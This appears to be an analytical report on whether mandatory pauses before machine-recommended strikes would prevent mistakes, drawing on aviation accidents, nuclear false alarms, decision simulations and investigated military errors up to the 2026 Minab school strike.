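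The five-second minimum rests on a similar assumption about how quickly people can understand a situation, which ARI based partly on the experiment with simple traffic videos. A fair test of a targeting system would give the officer several targets at once, radio calls to answer and a few false alarms. If officers then needed 40 seconds to notice a wrong identification, a five-second minimum could mislead the system's designers or buyers into thinking somebody would catch its mistakes.

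### Alerts that pilots should not debate

Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system that warns pilots about nearby aircraft. If a collision seems likely, it issues a resolution advisory, an instruction to climb or descend. The systems on the two aircraft coordinate their instructions so that one aircraft climbs and the other descends. This works only if neither crew does the opposite of its instruction.

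On 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a Boeing cargo plane collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. The BFU, Germany's air accident investigation agency, reconstructed the final minute in its *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004).

| Seconds before collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | Both systems warn of nearby traffic |
| 43 | A controller starts telling the Tupolev crew to descend |
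| 36 | The Tupolev starts down as its system says "climb"; the Boeing's system says "descend" |
| 33 | The Tupolev's copilot points out that the system says to climb |
| 29 | The controller repeats the order to descend |
| 22 | The Boeing's system says "increase descent" |
| 8 | The Tupolev's system says "increase climb", and the copilot objects again |

When the copilot first objected, the instructor in charge of the Tupolev replied that the controller was guiding them down. The pilot flying briefly pulled back on the controls, then resumed the descent after the controller repeated the order. The controller also told the crew that the other aircraft was to their right, when it was to their left. He was handling two workstations alone and did not know that the systems had issued advisories.

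The crew had more than half a minute after the advisory, but little chance of working out which instruction to trust. They could not hear the Boeing's system telling its pilots to descend, and the international rules were incomplete and partly contradictory. BFU investigators, quoted by FlightGlobal, say the system is designed for only one procedure after an advisory, which is to follow it. The BFU recommended that pilots do so immediately, even if a controller disagrees, unless obeying would endanger the aircraft, and pilots now learn to follow advisories.

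The Überlingen collision is the best argument from aviation against requiring people to deliberate on a machine's recommendation. A human overruled a machine that was right, and 71 people died. Supporters of faster targeting could fairly say that deliberation can also cause deaths when a machine is more reliable than the person checking it.

However, the collision-avoidance system has a much easier task than a program that identifies militants. It uses altitudes and positions that both aircraft make available, and it only has to calculate how to keep them apart. A false alarm usually leads to an unnecessary climb, which the pilot can reverse a minute later. A targeting program may have to infer who a man is from his phone records, and a strike on the wrong man cannot be reversed. The closest military equivalent to a resolution advisory is an order to intercept a shell in flight, which ARI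 would exclude from its minimum deliberation time.

### The wrong engine

A crew near Kegworth in England made the opposite mistake and acted too soon. On 8 January 1989, a fan blade broke in the left engine of a British Midland Boeing 737. Trimble's *Report on the accident to Boeing 737-400 G-OBME near Kegworth, Leicestershire* (1990) describes severe vibration and a smell of burning, but no fire warning. The commander asked which engine was causing trouble. "It's the le... it's the right one," the first officer replied. Nineteen seconds after the vibration began, the commander told him to throttle back the right engine, which was working normally.

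The shuddering then stopped, which persuaded both men that they had chosen correctly. They shut down the right engine two minutes and seven seconds after the vibration began. The damaged engine kept running until it lost power on the final approach, 2.4 nautical miles from the runway. The crew could not restart the good engine in time, and forty-seven people died.

Trimble concludes that the crew reacted "prematurely" and contrary to their training, without taking in what the engine instruments showed. A five-second wait would have made no difference, because they had already taken 19 seconds to react. They then had more than a minute and a half between throttling the engine back and shutting it down, but radio calls took up much of that time. The commander hesitated before the shutdown, saying "let's just see", but by then the shuddering had stopped, so their mistaken choice of engine seemed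 correct.

Better information was available in the cabin. The Air Accidents Investigation Branch's investigation, led by Trimble, found that many passengers and three cabin attendants had seen signs of fire from the left engine. When the commander announced that the trouble was in the right engine, many of those passengers were puzzled, but none mentioned the discrepancy to the cabin crew. The commander had asked the senior attendant whether there was smoke in the cabin, but not whether anyone had seen which engine was on fire.

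About seven minutes after the vibration began, the commander started to review what had happened, asking, "Now what indications did we actually get?" Air traffic control interrupted him with a new heading, a lower altitude and a new radio frequency. More than eleven minutes remained before the left engine failed, so an uninterrupted review might have saved the aircraft. Likewise, a targeting officer would benefit more from a minute without new files or calls than from a countdown during which both keep arriving.

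### Which strikes allow a pause?

These accidents suggest that a pause is most useful when the situation is stable, more information is likely to arrive and the action would be hard to undo. The Kegworth crew were in roughly that position. Their aircraft could still fly, they could have learned more from the instruments and the people in the cabin, and restarting an engine takes time. By contrast, the crew of flight 1549 were losing height, and the Tupolev's crew were seconds from a collision that a climb could have prevented.

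A planned strike on a building usually meets all three conditions. The building will still be there tomorrow, analysts can watch who goes in and out, and nobody can undo the explosion. But the pause would have to last minutes rather than seconds, and judging by Kegworth, it should probably come before the commander has settled on an answer.

Short-notice strikes vary more in how much time they allow. If a drone can keep watching a parked lorry, the commander has time to decide, even if the lorry has only just appeared. If the lorry is about to drive into a crowded town, waiting may lose the chance to strike it safely. The captain over New York similarly lost the chance to reach a runway, but he had to land somewhere, whereas a commander can often let a target go and look for it again later. When the vehicle is a rocket launcher preparing to fire, letting it go may also lead to deaths.

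A missile approaching a ship fails the test of stability, though mistakenly shooting down an airliner is as irreversible as mistakenly striking a house. The crew may have to rely on decisions made beforehand and on well-practised intuition. Crews have shot down friendly and civilian aircraft in such conditions, so a quick decision is not reliable just because there is no time to pause.

Commanders can sometimes gain time by taking reversible steps first. If an aircraft needs eight minutes to reach a target, it can set off while an officer reviews the file, so the review does not delay the strike. The officer can then approve or refuse the strike just before weapon release. Refusing may be harder once the aircraft is overhead, so it would be safer for someone who did not order the flight to decide.

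## What does nuclear command show about short decision times?

A bomber can take off while an officer is still reviewing its target because the crew can turn back, but nobody can recall a ballistic missile after launch. Under an option called launch under attack, a US president could fire the country's land-based nuclear missiles after sensors report an incoming strike but before it destroys them. The president would have minutes to decide whether to trust a machine's warning, and a mistake could kill millions of people.

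### From detection to launch

The table combines estimates from *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025), a report for the Federation of American Scientists, and *Defense Primer* (2024), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress. The times for sending the order and firing come from Bruce Blair, an expert on American nuclear command.

| Step | Usual estimate |
|---|---|
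| Satellites detect the heat of the rocket engines | Almost at once |
| Warning teams give a first assessment and may alert the president | Within minutes |
| Ground radars pick up long-range missiles in flight | About 10 minutes after launch |
| The president hears the evidence and the options, and decides | Less than 10 minutes |
| The Pentagon sends the order | About 1 minute |
| American land-based missiles fire | 2 minutes after the order arrives |
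| American submarines are ready to fire | About 15 minutes after the order |
| Missiles fired from Russia land | About 30 minutes after launch |
| Missiles fired from submarines near the coast land | About 15 minutes after launch |

If missiles were launched from Russia and no other step took any time, a US president could wait up to 27 minutes after the launch to decide how to respond. Analysts estimate less than ten minutes because staff must first assess the warning, reach the president and explain the options, and missiles from submarines might hit the command centres sooner. Ronald Reagan wrote in his memoirs of having six minutes to respond to "a blip on a radar scope", and the title of a 2016 article by the analyst Jeffrey Lewis puts the figure at four.

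Robert Kehler, a retired general who led US Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that junior staff normally check a warning before more senior advisers, and finally the president, join the discussion. In a massive surprise attack, officers would probably bring in the president immediately, skipping some of these checks when there is least time to correct a mistake.

Planners do much of the other work in advance. They choose targets, match weapons to them and have lawyers review the plans. The president then picks from a short list in a briefcase carried by a military aide. Pilots prepare for engine failure on take-off in much the same way, and RUSI's *The Hour That Worked* recommends the approach for conventional strikes. But planners cannot determine in advance whether a particular warning is real.

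### Four false alarms

On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) showed a large Soviet missile attack. Somebody had fed a training scenario into the live warning computers. Fighter aircraft took off, and officers checked directly with the radar and satellite stations, which had detected nothing. The alarm lasted about six minutes.

On 3 June 1980, a faulty computer chip inserted false numbers of missiles into warning messages, and American bomber crews started their engines. This alarm also ended within minutes. The displays at different command posts did not match, and the sensors again showed no launches. The fault returned three days later.

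On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system indicated that five American missiles had been launched. Sunlight reflected from clouds had registered as rocket engines. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, had a few minutes to decide what to tell his superiors, and he reported a malfunction. He later explained that a real first strike would hardly consist of only five missiles, and that he distrusted the new system. Ground radars had not detected any missiles, but missiles that far away would still have been out of range. Radar could confirm that there was no attack only after he had made his report.

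On 25 January 1995, Russian radar operators saw a rocket rising off the coast of Norway that resembled a missile from an American submarine. Scientists had launched it to study the northern lights, and Norway's advance notice had not reached the radar crew. Officers activated President Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase. After tracking the rocket for several minutes, they could tell it was not heading for Russia.

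In the two American cases, officers identified the false alarm mainly by checking a second source. Waiting would not have helped anyone who only watched the screen in 1979, because the training scenario would have continued to show an attack. In 1995, extra time was enough because the same radar provided better information as the rocket flew on. Petrov relied mainly on his knowledge of how a nuclear war would probably start. Even where a second source was decisive, officers needed minutes to consult it.

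American warning teams now compare data from two kinds of sensor that work on different physical principles, such as infrared satellites and ground radars. A little arithmetic shows why. Real attacks are so rare that even a good detector's alarms will nearly all be false:

share of alarms that are real = (p × d) ÷ (p × d + f)

Here p is the chance of an attack in a given year, d is the chance that the system detects it, and f is the expected number of false alarms a year. Suppose p is 1 in 1,000, d is 99 per cent and the system gives one false alarm every ten years. Only about 1 per cent of its alarms would be real. Now suppose a radar also detects 99 per cent of real attacks and wrongly confirms one false alarm in 1,000. About 91 per cent of the alarms that both sensors reported would be real.

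The calculation assumes that the two sensors make mistakes independently. The 1979 error arose in the computers that displayed the data, so the officers had to check with the sensor stations. The president could also order a launch before the radars had seen anything. Knight-Boyle points out that even when both sensors agree, neither can tell whether a missile carries a nuclear or a conventional warhead, and teams may be unable to predict where a manoeuvring hypersonic weapon will land.

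People must also be willing to believe the second source. In January 2018, an employee of Hawaii's emergency agency pushed the wrong button and told residents that a missile was coming. The military had detected no missile, but the agency took 38 minutes to send a correction by text message. Knight-Boyle asks what might have happened if the false alarm had come during a conflict with a nuclear power, when people could have suspected that a cyberattack had blinded the sensors.

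All four Cold War and post-Cold War alarms ended without a launch, which is some evidence that the checks work. But officers dismissed both American alarms before anyone asked President Jimmy Carter for a decision, so those two cases offer little evidence of what a president would do if the staff were still unsure.

### Six days to decide about Cuba

John F. Kennedy had much longer to decide in October 1962, after American aircraft photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites in Cuba. On the first day, he and most of his advisers favoured bombing the sites. The Soviet government did not know that he had found them, so he and his advisers could argue in secret for most of a week. The air force could not promise to destroy every missile, and some advisers feared Soviet retaliation against Berlin. On 22 October, Kennedy announced a naval blockade instead, which left him free to bomb later. The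 Soviet Union withdrew the missiles.

In a television interview that December, Kennedy said he would probably have chosen less prudently if forced to act in the first 24 hours. Americans later learned that Soviet troops in Cuba already had short-range nuclear weapons, so an invasion would have been more dangerous than his advisers realised.

This is a good example of people using time well, but it cannot show how much the time itself helped. The same days also brought new intelligence, new arguments and more people into the discussion. Nobody knows what would have followed an air strike, and the peaceful ending makes the decision look better, just as bad outcomes led doctors to find more errors in their colleagues' diagnoses. Kennedy also had weeks to consider the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion, which he approved and which failed. During the missile crisis, days of discussion did not remove misperception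 or rigid assumptions. Paul (2026), in *Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision-making*, uses the crisis as an example of how both can bring nuclear states close to catastrophe.

### Volunteers as president

Sharon Weiner, a political scientist at American University, and Moritz Kütt, a researcher at the University of Hamburg's peace research institute, built a virtual-reality simulation of an attack. They called it the Nuclear Biscuit, after the card a president uses to prove their identity. According to Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security, they collected data from Princeton students and Washington policy professionals between September and December 2021.

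Each participant plays the US president and learns that missiles seem to be approaching. Advisers explain that the United States will lose its land-based missiles unless it launches them before the attack arrives. They offer three ways to retaliate, but participants can also decline to respond. *15 Minutes to Save the World*, an account from Kütt's institute, IFSH, says that the three retaliatory options would kill between 5 and 45 million people.

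Most participants chose to launch, though accounts differ on how many. In December 2021, Kütt said that the great majority so far had picked one of the three options and very few had decided not to respond, according to *15 minutes to save the world*, a Guardian article reprinted by ISPR. Riles puts the share at two-thirds in *Inside the Nuclear Decision*, an April 2026 podcast interview with Weiner. IFSH gives the time limit as 15 minutes and Riles gives it as seven, perhaps because IFSH counts the whole crisis and Riles counts only the final decision.

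The neuroscientist Moran Cerf says in The New European's *The brain and the bomb* that many people who tried the simulation at the Munich Security Conference in 2020 decided within five of their 15 minutes. This is a second-hand account of a public demonstration, so it deserves less weight than the later data, but it resembles the experiment in which trainee surgeons with twice as much time used little of it.

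Weiner said that participants wished they knew more but felt pressure to decide anyway. She and Kütt conclude that the results cast doubt on the assumption that a president would weigh the options rationally. However, choosing to launch is not irrational in itself, since someone might believe that retaliation would prevent further attacks. How participants reached their choices would be better evidence for the conclusion than the choices themselves. Other researchers could check it using the transcripts of the sessions and interviews that Weiner and Kütt have deposited (*Nuclear Biscuit*, 2025).

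None of these accounts compares people who had a few minutes with people who had an hour. The simulation therefore shows what people do under severe time pressure, but not how much the pressure changes their choice.

Weiner's later work suggests that the list of options also affects the decision. In a survey experiment described in Scientific American's *In Deciding to Launch a Nuclear Strike, Humans Are Shockingly Suggestible*, more people declined to launch when "don't launch" was listed beside the strike options, even though they could refuse either way. Many of those who switched would otherwise have picked the option with the fewest deaths.

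Paul Slovic, Daniel Post and colleagues found a related effect when they asked Americans to imagine a war with Iran in which a nuclear strike would save American troops. When the survey offered one strike that would kill 100,000 civilians and another that would kill two million, some people who would have refused if offered only one strike chose the smaller one. It looked acceptable next to the larger one, which psychologists call the decoy effect.

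Weiner wants advisers to present not launching as prominently as the strike options, and The Arithmetic of Compassion's *Charting a Path Beyond Nuclear Weapons* (2026) would add "pause and verify" as an option. The same change would be easy to make in a targeting program. If the screen has only an "approve" button, an officer who waits sixty seconds may still not think of asking for another hour of drone footage. Buttons for "reject" and "ask for more information" would keep those choices visible throughout the wait.

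### Giving the president longer

The ten-minute limit comes partly from how fast missiles arrive and partly from policy. The president needs to respond before an incoming missile lands only to use weapons that it might destroy. American submarines at sea would probably survive, and bombers could leave their bases early in a crisis. Britain's nuclear force relies entirely on submarines, and its launch procedure takes around 60 minutes from the prime minister's instruction to the first missile, according to The New World's *The brain and the bomb*.

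Global Zero, a group that seeks to abolish nuclear weapons, wants to remove the deadline. Its *At Munich Security Conference, World Leaders Experience Nuclear Crisis in VR* proposes ending launch on warning, lowering the alert level of the missiles and phasing out the land-based ones. Ending launch on warning would change the plan but leave the missiles able to fire in minutes. Lower alert levels would impose a physical delay. For example, if crews stored warheads apart from their missiles, they would have to attach them before launch, which might take hours. This resembles a minimum deliberation time, except that much of the delay would come after the order, when a president who learned that the warning was false could still cancel it.

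Supporters of the current policy reply that prompt launch helps deter an attack. An enemy who knew the missiles would stay in their silos might be more tempted to destroy them there. Lower alert levels could also make a crisis more dangerous, because each side might rush to ready its missiles first. The Congressional Research Service also reports the argument that a president can already choose to wait and would be unlikely to interpret an ambiguous warning as an all-out attack. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Can Start Nuclear War?* adds that no rule requires the president to launch.

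A president can choose to wait, but this option protects against a mistake only if a president under pressure would use it. Most of Weiner and Kütt's participants could have waited but did not. A president, unlike them, would have had briefings and perhaps rehearsals, so their choices give reason to doubt that a president would wait but do not settle the question. The deterrence argument is also hard to test, since nobody can count the attacks that prompt launch has prevented. It seems weaker for a country whose submarines could retaliate anyway, because destroying its silos would not save the attacker from a nuclear response.

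The dispute matters less when there are no incoming missiles. If a president suddenly asked to use nuclear weapons first, Kehler told Knight-Boyle, officers would have time to ask why and bring in other advisers. Some members of Congress want the president to consult them in such cases, but accept that there would be no time during an attack. Like ARI's exclusions for missile defence, their approach limits the requirement to deliberate to cases where there is time for it.

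### Would faster machines leave more time?

The president would also have longer to decide if the steps before the decision took less time. Supporters of AI in early warning expect software to process sensor data faster and with fewer errors, which would leave leaders more of the half-hour. *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) argues that this gain may be an illusion, because people would have to spend time checking the software's answer.

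They give three reasons why checking would be necessary. Tests can show how often a system is right, but cannot guarantee that it is right in a particular case. Image-recognition systems also make mistakes that no person would make, such as reading a stop sign with tape on it as a speed limit sign. And staff may be unable to find out why the software reached its conclusion, which makes the conclusion slower to check. If the software saved two minutes of analysis but staff spent four minutes verifying the result, the president would have two minutes less to decide than without the software.

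Their case is stronger because real attacks are rare. If AI cut false alarms in the earlier example from one every ten years to one every hundred, about 91 per cent of alarms would still be false, so skipping the second check would be unsafe.

There is also less time to save than claimed. Satellites already detect a launch almost instantly, and faster software cannot make a missile come within radar range sooner. AI could shorten only the work in between, such as combining reports and preparing the briefing. It might help more by spotting preparations for an attack hours or days beforehand, although these are more ambiguous than a rocket in flight.

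The objection is weaker if staff can check an AI warning against radar, as they already do with satellite warnings. The software would then add little extra checking, and verification would not use up the minutes it saved. Amoroso and colleagues say only that verification "may" cancel the gain. They infer this from known weaknesses of machine learning and do not time any warning crew. They also describe the benefit to leaders as an expectation. An exercise could settle much of this by giving crews true and false warnings, with and without the software, and measuring how long they took to reach a correct assessment.

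Leaders might also trust a quick answer too much. McDermott (2026) argues that emerging technologies may worsen several biases in nuclear decisions, including overconfidence and the illusion of validity, which is unjustified confidence in one's own judgement. A president shown a warning that software rated 99 per cent certain might spend the extra minutes choosing a target instead of questioning the warning.

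Whether people spend the time that software saves on deliberation depends on what their superiors want from them. Amoroso and colleagues cite Israeli sources who told +972 Magazine that automation in Gaza increased the number of targets produced from 50 a year to 100 a day, and that superiors judged staff by how many they produced. A president facing a missile warning has no such number to maintain, so any minutes that AI saved would be more likely to go to the decision.

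## What do investigated military errors show about time?

Military investigators have reconstructed some mistaken attacks almost minute by minute. Air-defence crews on an American cruiser in 1988 and at two Patriot batteries in 2003 fired within seconds or minutes. Drone crews in Afghanistan in 2010 and 2021 watched their targets for hours and still misidentified them. The school in Minab that American missiles hit in 2026 had been wrongly listed as a military building for years.

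Taken literally, a five-second minimum would have affected at most one of these attacks, because in the others somebody already took longer than that. The table uses a more generous test. It gives judgements, which no investigation tested, about whether an extra pause just before firing would have prevented each mistake. Where no machine recommended the target, the crew's own identification counts as the recommendation.

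| Attack | Time before firing | Extra five seconds | Extra minute | Extra hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran Air 655, 1988 | Under 4 minutes | Unlikely | Possibly | Yes, but useless against a real attack |
| British Tornado, 2003 | About 1 minute | Possibly | Probably | Yes, but useless against a real attack |
| US Navy F/A-18, 2003 | Probably seconds | Unlikely | Probably | Yes, but useless against a real attack |
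| Uruzgan convoy, 2010 | More than 3 hours | No | Unlikely | Possibly |
| Kabul car, 2021 | About 8 hours | No | Possibly | Probably |
| Minab school, 2026 | Years on a target list | No | Unlikely | Probably, if someone checked recent images |

### The airliner that seemed to dive

On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air flight 655, an Airbus bound for Dubai, took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that airlines shared with the Iranian air force. About seven minutes later, the Vincennes shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the American investigation, calculated that the captain, Will Rogers, had about three minutes and 40 seconds between hearing of a possible threat and deciding to fire.

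Recordings from the ship's Aegis combat system show that it correctly tracked the aircraft climbing past 12,000 feet and received its civilian code. But a sailor reported a military code, which probably came from another aircraft on the ground at the airport, and others began to describe an F-14 fighter descending towards the ship. The display showed altitude only as a number, so a sailor had to compare two readings to see that the aircraft was climbing. One officer told Rogers it might be a commercial flight. Fogarty thought stress had led the crew to unconsciously distort the data to fit the attack they expected. He found that Rogers had acted prudently given what they told him.

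Rogers first meant to fire when the aircraft came within 20 nautical miles, but he waited until it was considerably closer while the ship broadcast warnings, most of them on a military frequency that airliners did not monitor. Another minute might have saved the Airbus if somebody had used it to read out the altitude twice, ten seconds apart. If the crew had spent it repeating that a fighter was diving at them, they would only have become more certain. Waiting another minute would also have been dangerous if they had been right, because the aircraft was covering more than six nautical miles a minute.

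### Two aircraft that looked like missiles

On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado that was returning to base, killing both crew members. Patriot's software had classified the aircraft as a radar-homing missile. The Tornado's identification equipment did not respond to the battery's signal, and the battery had no working link to the wider air-defence network, which might have corrected the error.

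According to the British Ministry of Defence's published summary of its inquiry, the Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. ARI's account gives less than ten seconds from detection to impact, which makes the error look harder to avoid than the inquiry found. The inquiry concluded that if the crew had held fire, the Tornado's flight path would have changed and the system would probably have reclassified it. Of all the cases, this one offers the best evidence for a short minimum delay, because an official investigation found that waiting would probably have prevented the error even if the crew had done nothing with the time.

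However, the crew thought a missile was about to hit their radar, and if it had been real, they might not have survived a one-minute wait.

The second shootdown came on 2 April, when another battery destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Nathan White. According to Paul Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018), the battery's screen showed a ballistic missile that did not exist. When the crew made their launchers ready, the system fired because it was in automatic mode. A rule requiring human approval to fire would have mattered more here than a minimum wait. With that rule in place, a minute's wait might have given the false track time to disappear.

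The US Army asked John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at its research laboratory, to study what had gone wrong. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he describes crews who trusted the automation without question. He blames designers who automated the controls without working out what job this left for people, and training that drilled fixed routines instead of judgement. Testers had seen the software misclassify aircraft well before the war. Hawley recommends expert crews, since a beginner given another ten seconds may still not recognise a false track.

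The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, pointed out in 2005 that real targets had been rare. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the main phase of the war, while Patriot crews faced nine ballistic missile attacks, so most alarms could easily be false, as with nuclear warnings. The crews had learned to react fast because the Army had prepared them for heavy missile attacks that did not come.

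### Watching a convoy for three hours

In the early hours of 21 February 2010, a Predator drone found three vehicles driving near American special forces in Uruzgan province, Afghanistan. The drone's crew, at an air base in Nevada, followed them for more than three hours. Helicopters then destroyed the vehicles with missiles. The passengers were civilians, and the US military's investigation found that up to 23 were killed.

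The crew kept finding reasons to believe they were watching fighters. When the passengers stopped at dawn to pray, a crew member took this as a sign that they were Taliban. Analysts in Florida watching the same video reported possible children, but the crew and the troops came to describe them as adolescents old enough to carry weapons. The convoy was several miles from the troops and driving away from them, but the Americans interpreted this as an attempt to outflank the troops.

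Major General Timothy McHale, who investigated the strike, blamed the Predator crew for inaccurate and unprofessional reporting, and command posts for failing to analyse the information they had. The ground commander who authorised the strike never received a fair account of the evidence, and a minute's pause would not have given him one.

An extra hour would have had a better chance of preventing the strike, because the vehicles would have driven still further from the troops and the claim of an imminent threat would have become harder to believe. A closer look did correct the error, but only after the helicopter crews had fired the first missiles. They stopped when they saw people in brightly coloured clothes who looked like women.

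### Watching a car for eight hours

On 29 August 2021, three days after a suicide bomber killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans at Kabul airport, American drones followed a white Toyota Corolla around the city for about eight hours. Intelligence reports had warned of another attack using a car of that type. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation. Analysts saw him visit a building they linked to Islamic State and load containers, probably of water, that they mistook for explosives. A drone fired at the car when he parked in the courtyard of his home. The missile killed ten civilians, seven of them children.

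Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force inspector general, reviewed the strike and called it an honest mistake that broke no law. He blamed a combination of errors in carrying it out, poor communication and confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes. Over eight hours, each ordinary errand seemed to the analysts to fit the suspected plot, so watching longer gave them more apparent evidence for it.

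Said also found that the video showed a child at the house two minutes before the launch, though he said the child was easy to miss unless someone was looking for one. An extra minute might therefore have saved the family if someone had been assigned to look for children. Among other changes, he recommended that strike teams include someone assigned to challenge the analysis.

An hour would probably have been enough even without a designated sceptic, because the car was parked in a family courtyard and people would have come and gone around it. But the team feared the car would soon leave for the airport and believed the courtyard was a safer place to hit it than a crowded street. So they would have asked for a waiver, and three days after the airport bombing, most commanders would have granted it.

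The Patriot air-defence crews had little chance to question the first classification, while the drone crews had hours but spent them gathering reasons to keep theirs. A minimum deliberation time measures only how long crews have before a strike, not how they use that time, so an auditor who looked only at the logs would have rated the Kabul strike as the most careful decision of all.

### Years on a target list

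On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, two American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, next to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. The provincial governor said the strike came an hour after the operation began, according to Amnesty International (2026). The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, reprinted from Bloomberg, reports more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults were killed.

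The school building had once been part of the base, and satellite images show the change. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), carrying an analysis by The Washington Post, dates the school's separate entrances to between mid-2015 and early 2016, and Google Earth shows an outdoor play area as early as 2017. The school also had a public website.

Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* reports that a US intelligence analyst recorded changes at the site in 2019, but in a system that was not connected to the main database for developing targets. Others reviewed the building in later years without updating that database. In a letter to Defense Secretary Hegseth, Senator Tim Kaine asks why the military kept revalidating the school as a target after the analyst had raised concerns (Kaine, 2026).

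There was another chance to catch the error in the final weeks. Aydogan (2026), summarising CNN's reporting in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*, writes that the Pentagon's target-development software alerted users to verify old information again. Much of the intelligence behind the war's first targets was more than ten years old. Analysts updated mobile and more threatening targets first, so fixed sites like this one came last. Cohen, in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, quotes two sources who said that senior commanders had bypassed the warnings for "expediency" as they rushed to supply targets.

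Their own side's plan rushed the commanders. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that, according to officials who spoke to Bloomberg, the administration's order for an overwhelming opening assault had cut the time for finalising targets. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that preparing a target list had taken staff hours in earlier conflicts, and that much of that work took minutes with Maven. Nobody from the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams reviewed the site, and Central Command's own team had shrunk from ten people to one.

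### What is known about AI at Minab

The Pentagon has not disclosed what part AI played. The available accounts of the internal investigation come from unnamed officials, who told Bloomberg that some Central Command staff relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Such reliance would be a form of automation bias. Zee News adds that there is no evidence that Maven malfunctioned or chose the school as a target by itself.

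Palantir says it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that nothing shows its software was at fault. It has since added tools to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target. A person familiar with the tools told Bloomberg that they had already found some anomalies.

In the leaked accounts, CNN's sources describe alerts that commanders saw and set aside, while Bloomberg's describe staff who assumed the software would warn them. Both could be true of different people or programs, but they call for different remedies. A commander who dismisses a warning needs a rule that is harder to override, whereas an analyst who never receives one needs better software or the habit of checking without it.

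The full investigation might resolve this. In March, Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) cited a New York Times report that military investigators had provisionally found the United States responsible. Human Rights Watch argued that using outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. The investigator gave Central Command a report in April. By mid-October the Pentagon had not released it, and Bloomberg's sources said senior officials wanted to wait until after the November elections at the earliest. The Pentagon said the investigation was continuing.

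A UN fact-finding mission has gone further and found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, because the failure to update the database and confirm the target "went beyond mere negligence", according to The Times of Israel's *UN mission*. It concluded that American forces knew of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building and acted recklessly. The mission is not a court, and the White House rejected its report. But if commanders did override warnings about the age of the data, that would support the finding of recklessness much better than an honest oversight would.

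### Which clock would have saved the school?

Five more seconds would not have changed the outcome in Minab. A minute was long enough to read an alert or find the school's website, but the commanders who reportedly bypassed the alerts already had that much time. In an hour, an analyst could probably have compared the target with a recent satellite image and seen painted walls and a football pitch.

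That hour would have to be review time, since the building had already been in the database for years.

A more useful rule against this error would be to lock the approval button until a person had checked the target against an image from, say, the past month. The software could already identify which records were old. Spending an hour on each of 1,000 targets would take 50 analysts 20 hours, or two and a half working days. Planners chose the war's start date, so they could have finished these checks beforehand or left the unchecked fixed sites until later in the week.

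There is also a case for pausing after a mistake. The first two stages of the damage assessment were complete within a week and showed that the United States was responsible. Cohen reports that Central Command then restricted access to interviews that could have helped other commanders avoid similar errors while strikes continued. By early July, it had not ordered the usual third stage, a full review of the intelligence. A US official told CNN that the separate investigation replaced that stage and needed more time because the failures went back years.

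In Foreign Policy In Focus, the journalist Brian Hudson proposes a "civilian stop rule". Credible evidence of grave civilian harm would suspend the targeting system in comparable missions until an independent review had examined the data and the approvals. He borrows the idea from software companies that stop releasing new features once a service has failed too often. Unlike a minimum deliberation time of a few seconds, this rule could have led someone to find other outdated records on the list. Commanders would object to losing a system during a war because of an error it may have done little to cause, so the rule would need a quick way to establish what had failed.

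### Tactical patience in Afghanistan

The war in Afghanistan offers broader evidence about whether waiting reduces civilian deaths overall, which individual disasters cannot show. American officers there used the term "tactical patience" for taking more time to understand a situation when troops were not in immediate danger. In July 2009, General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded the NATO-led force, restricted air strikes on houses and told troops to consider withdrawing from a fight instead of calling in a bomb.

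The UN mission in Afghanistan attributed 828 civilian deaths to Afghan government and international forces in 2008, 596 in 2009 and 440 in 2010. Total civilian deaths rose over the same period, so less fighting does not explain the decline. Larry Lewis, who led American military studies of civilian casualties in Afghanistan, concluded in *Reducing and Mitigating Civilian Casualties* (2013) that forces could reduce the harm without sacrificing their mission. He recommended tactical patience as one way to do this.

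These figures do not show the effect of time alone, because McChrystal's directive also ruled out some strikes and troops received new training and guidance. The Uruzgan strike happened seven months after the directive, under the same commander and despite his policy of patience. The policy probably helped, but mainly by giving troops permission to do something other than fire, which a countdown does not do.

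Drones can usually watch a target for much longer than crewed aircraft can, but this did not by itself protect civilians in Afghanistan. *Changing of the Guard* (2013), by Lewis and Sarah Holewinski, who then ran an organisation for civilian victims of war, reported that drone strikes there were about ten times as likely per attack to cause civilian casualties as strikes by crewed aircraft. The underlying data are classified, and drones may have received harder targets, so the comparison does not show that longer observation causes harm. Lewis and Holewinski suggest that drone crews needed better training in avoiding civilian casualties.

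### The strikes that nobody investigates

Investigators examined the attacks in the table because they went wrong. A pause that prevents a mistake usually leaves nothing to investigate or report. A congressional hearing in September 2026 opened with an exception, according to Military Times. In Kirkuk, Iraq, in 2004, squad leader Nick Ellison came across two young men firing a machine gun from a car. He made eye contact with one of them, saw panic and told his soldiers not to shoot the men, who were celebrating their brother's wedding.

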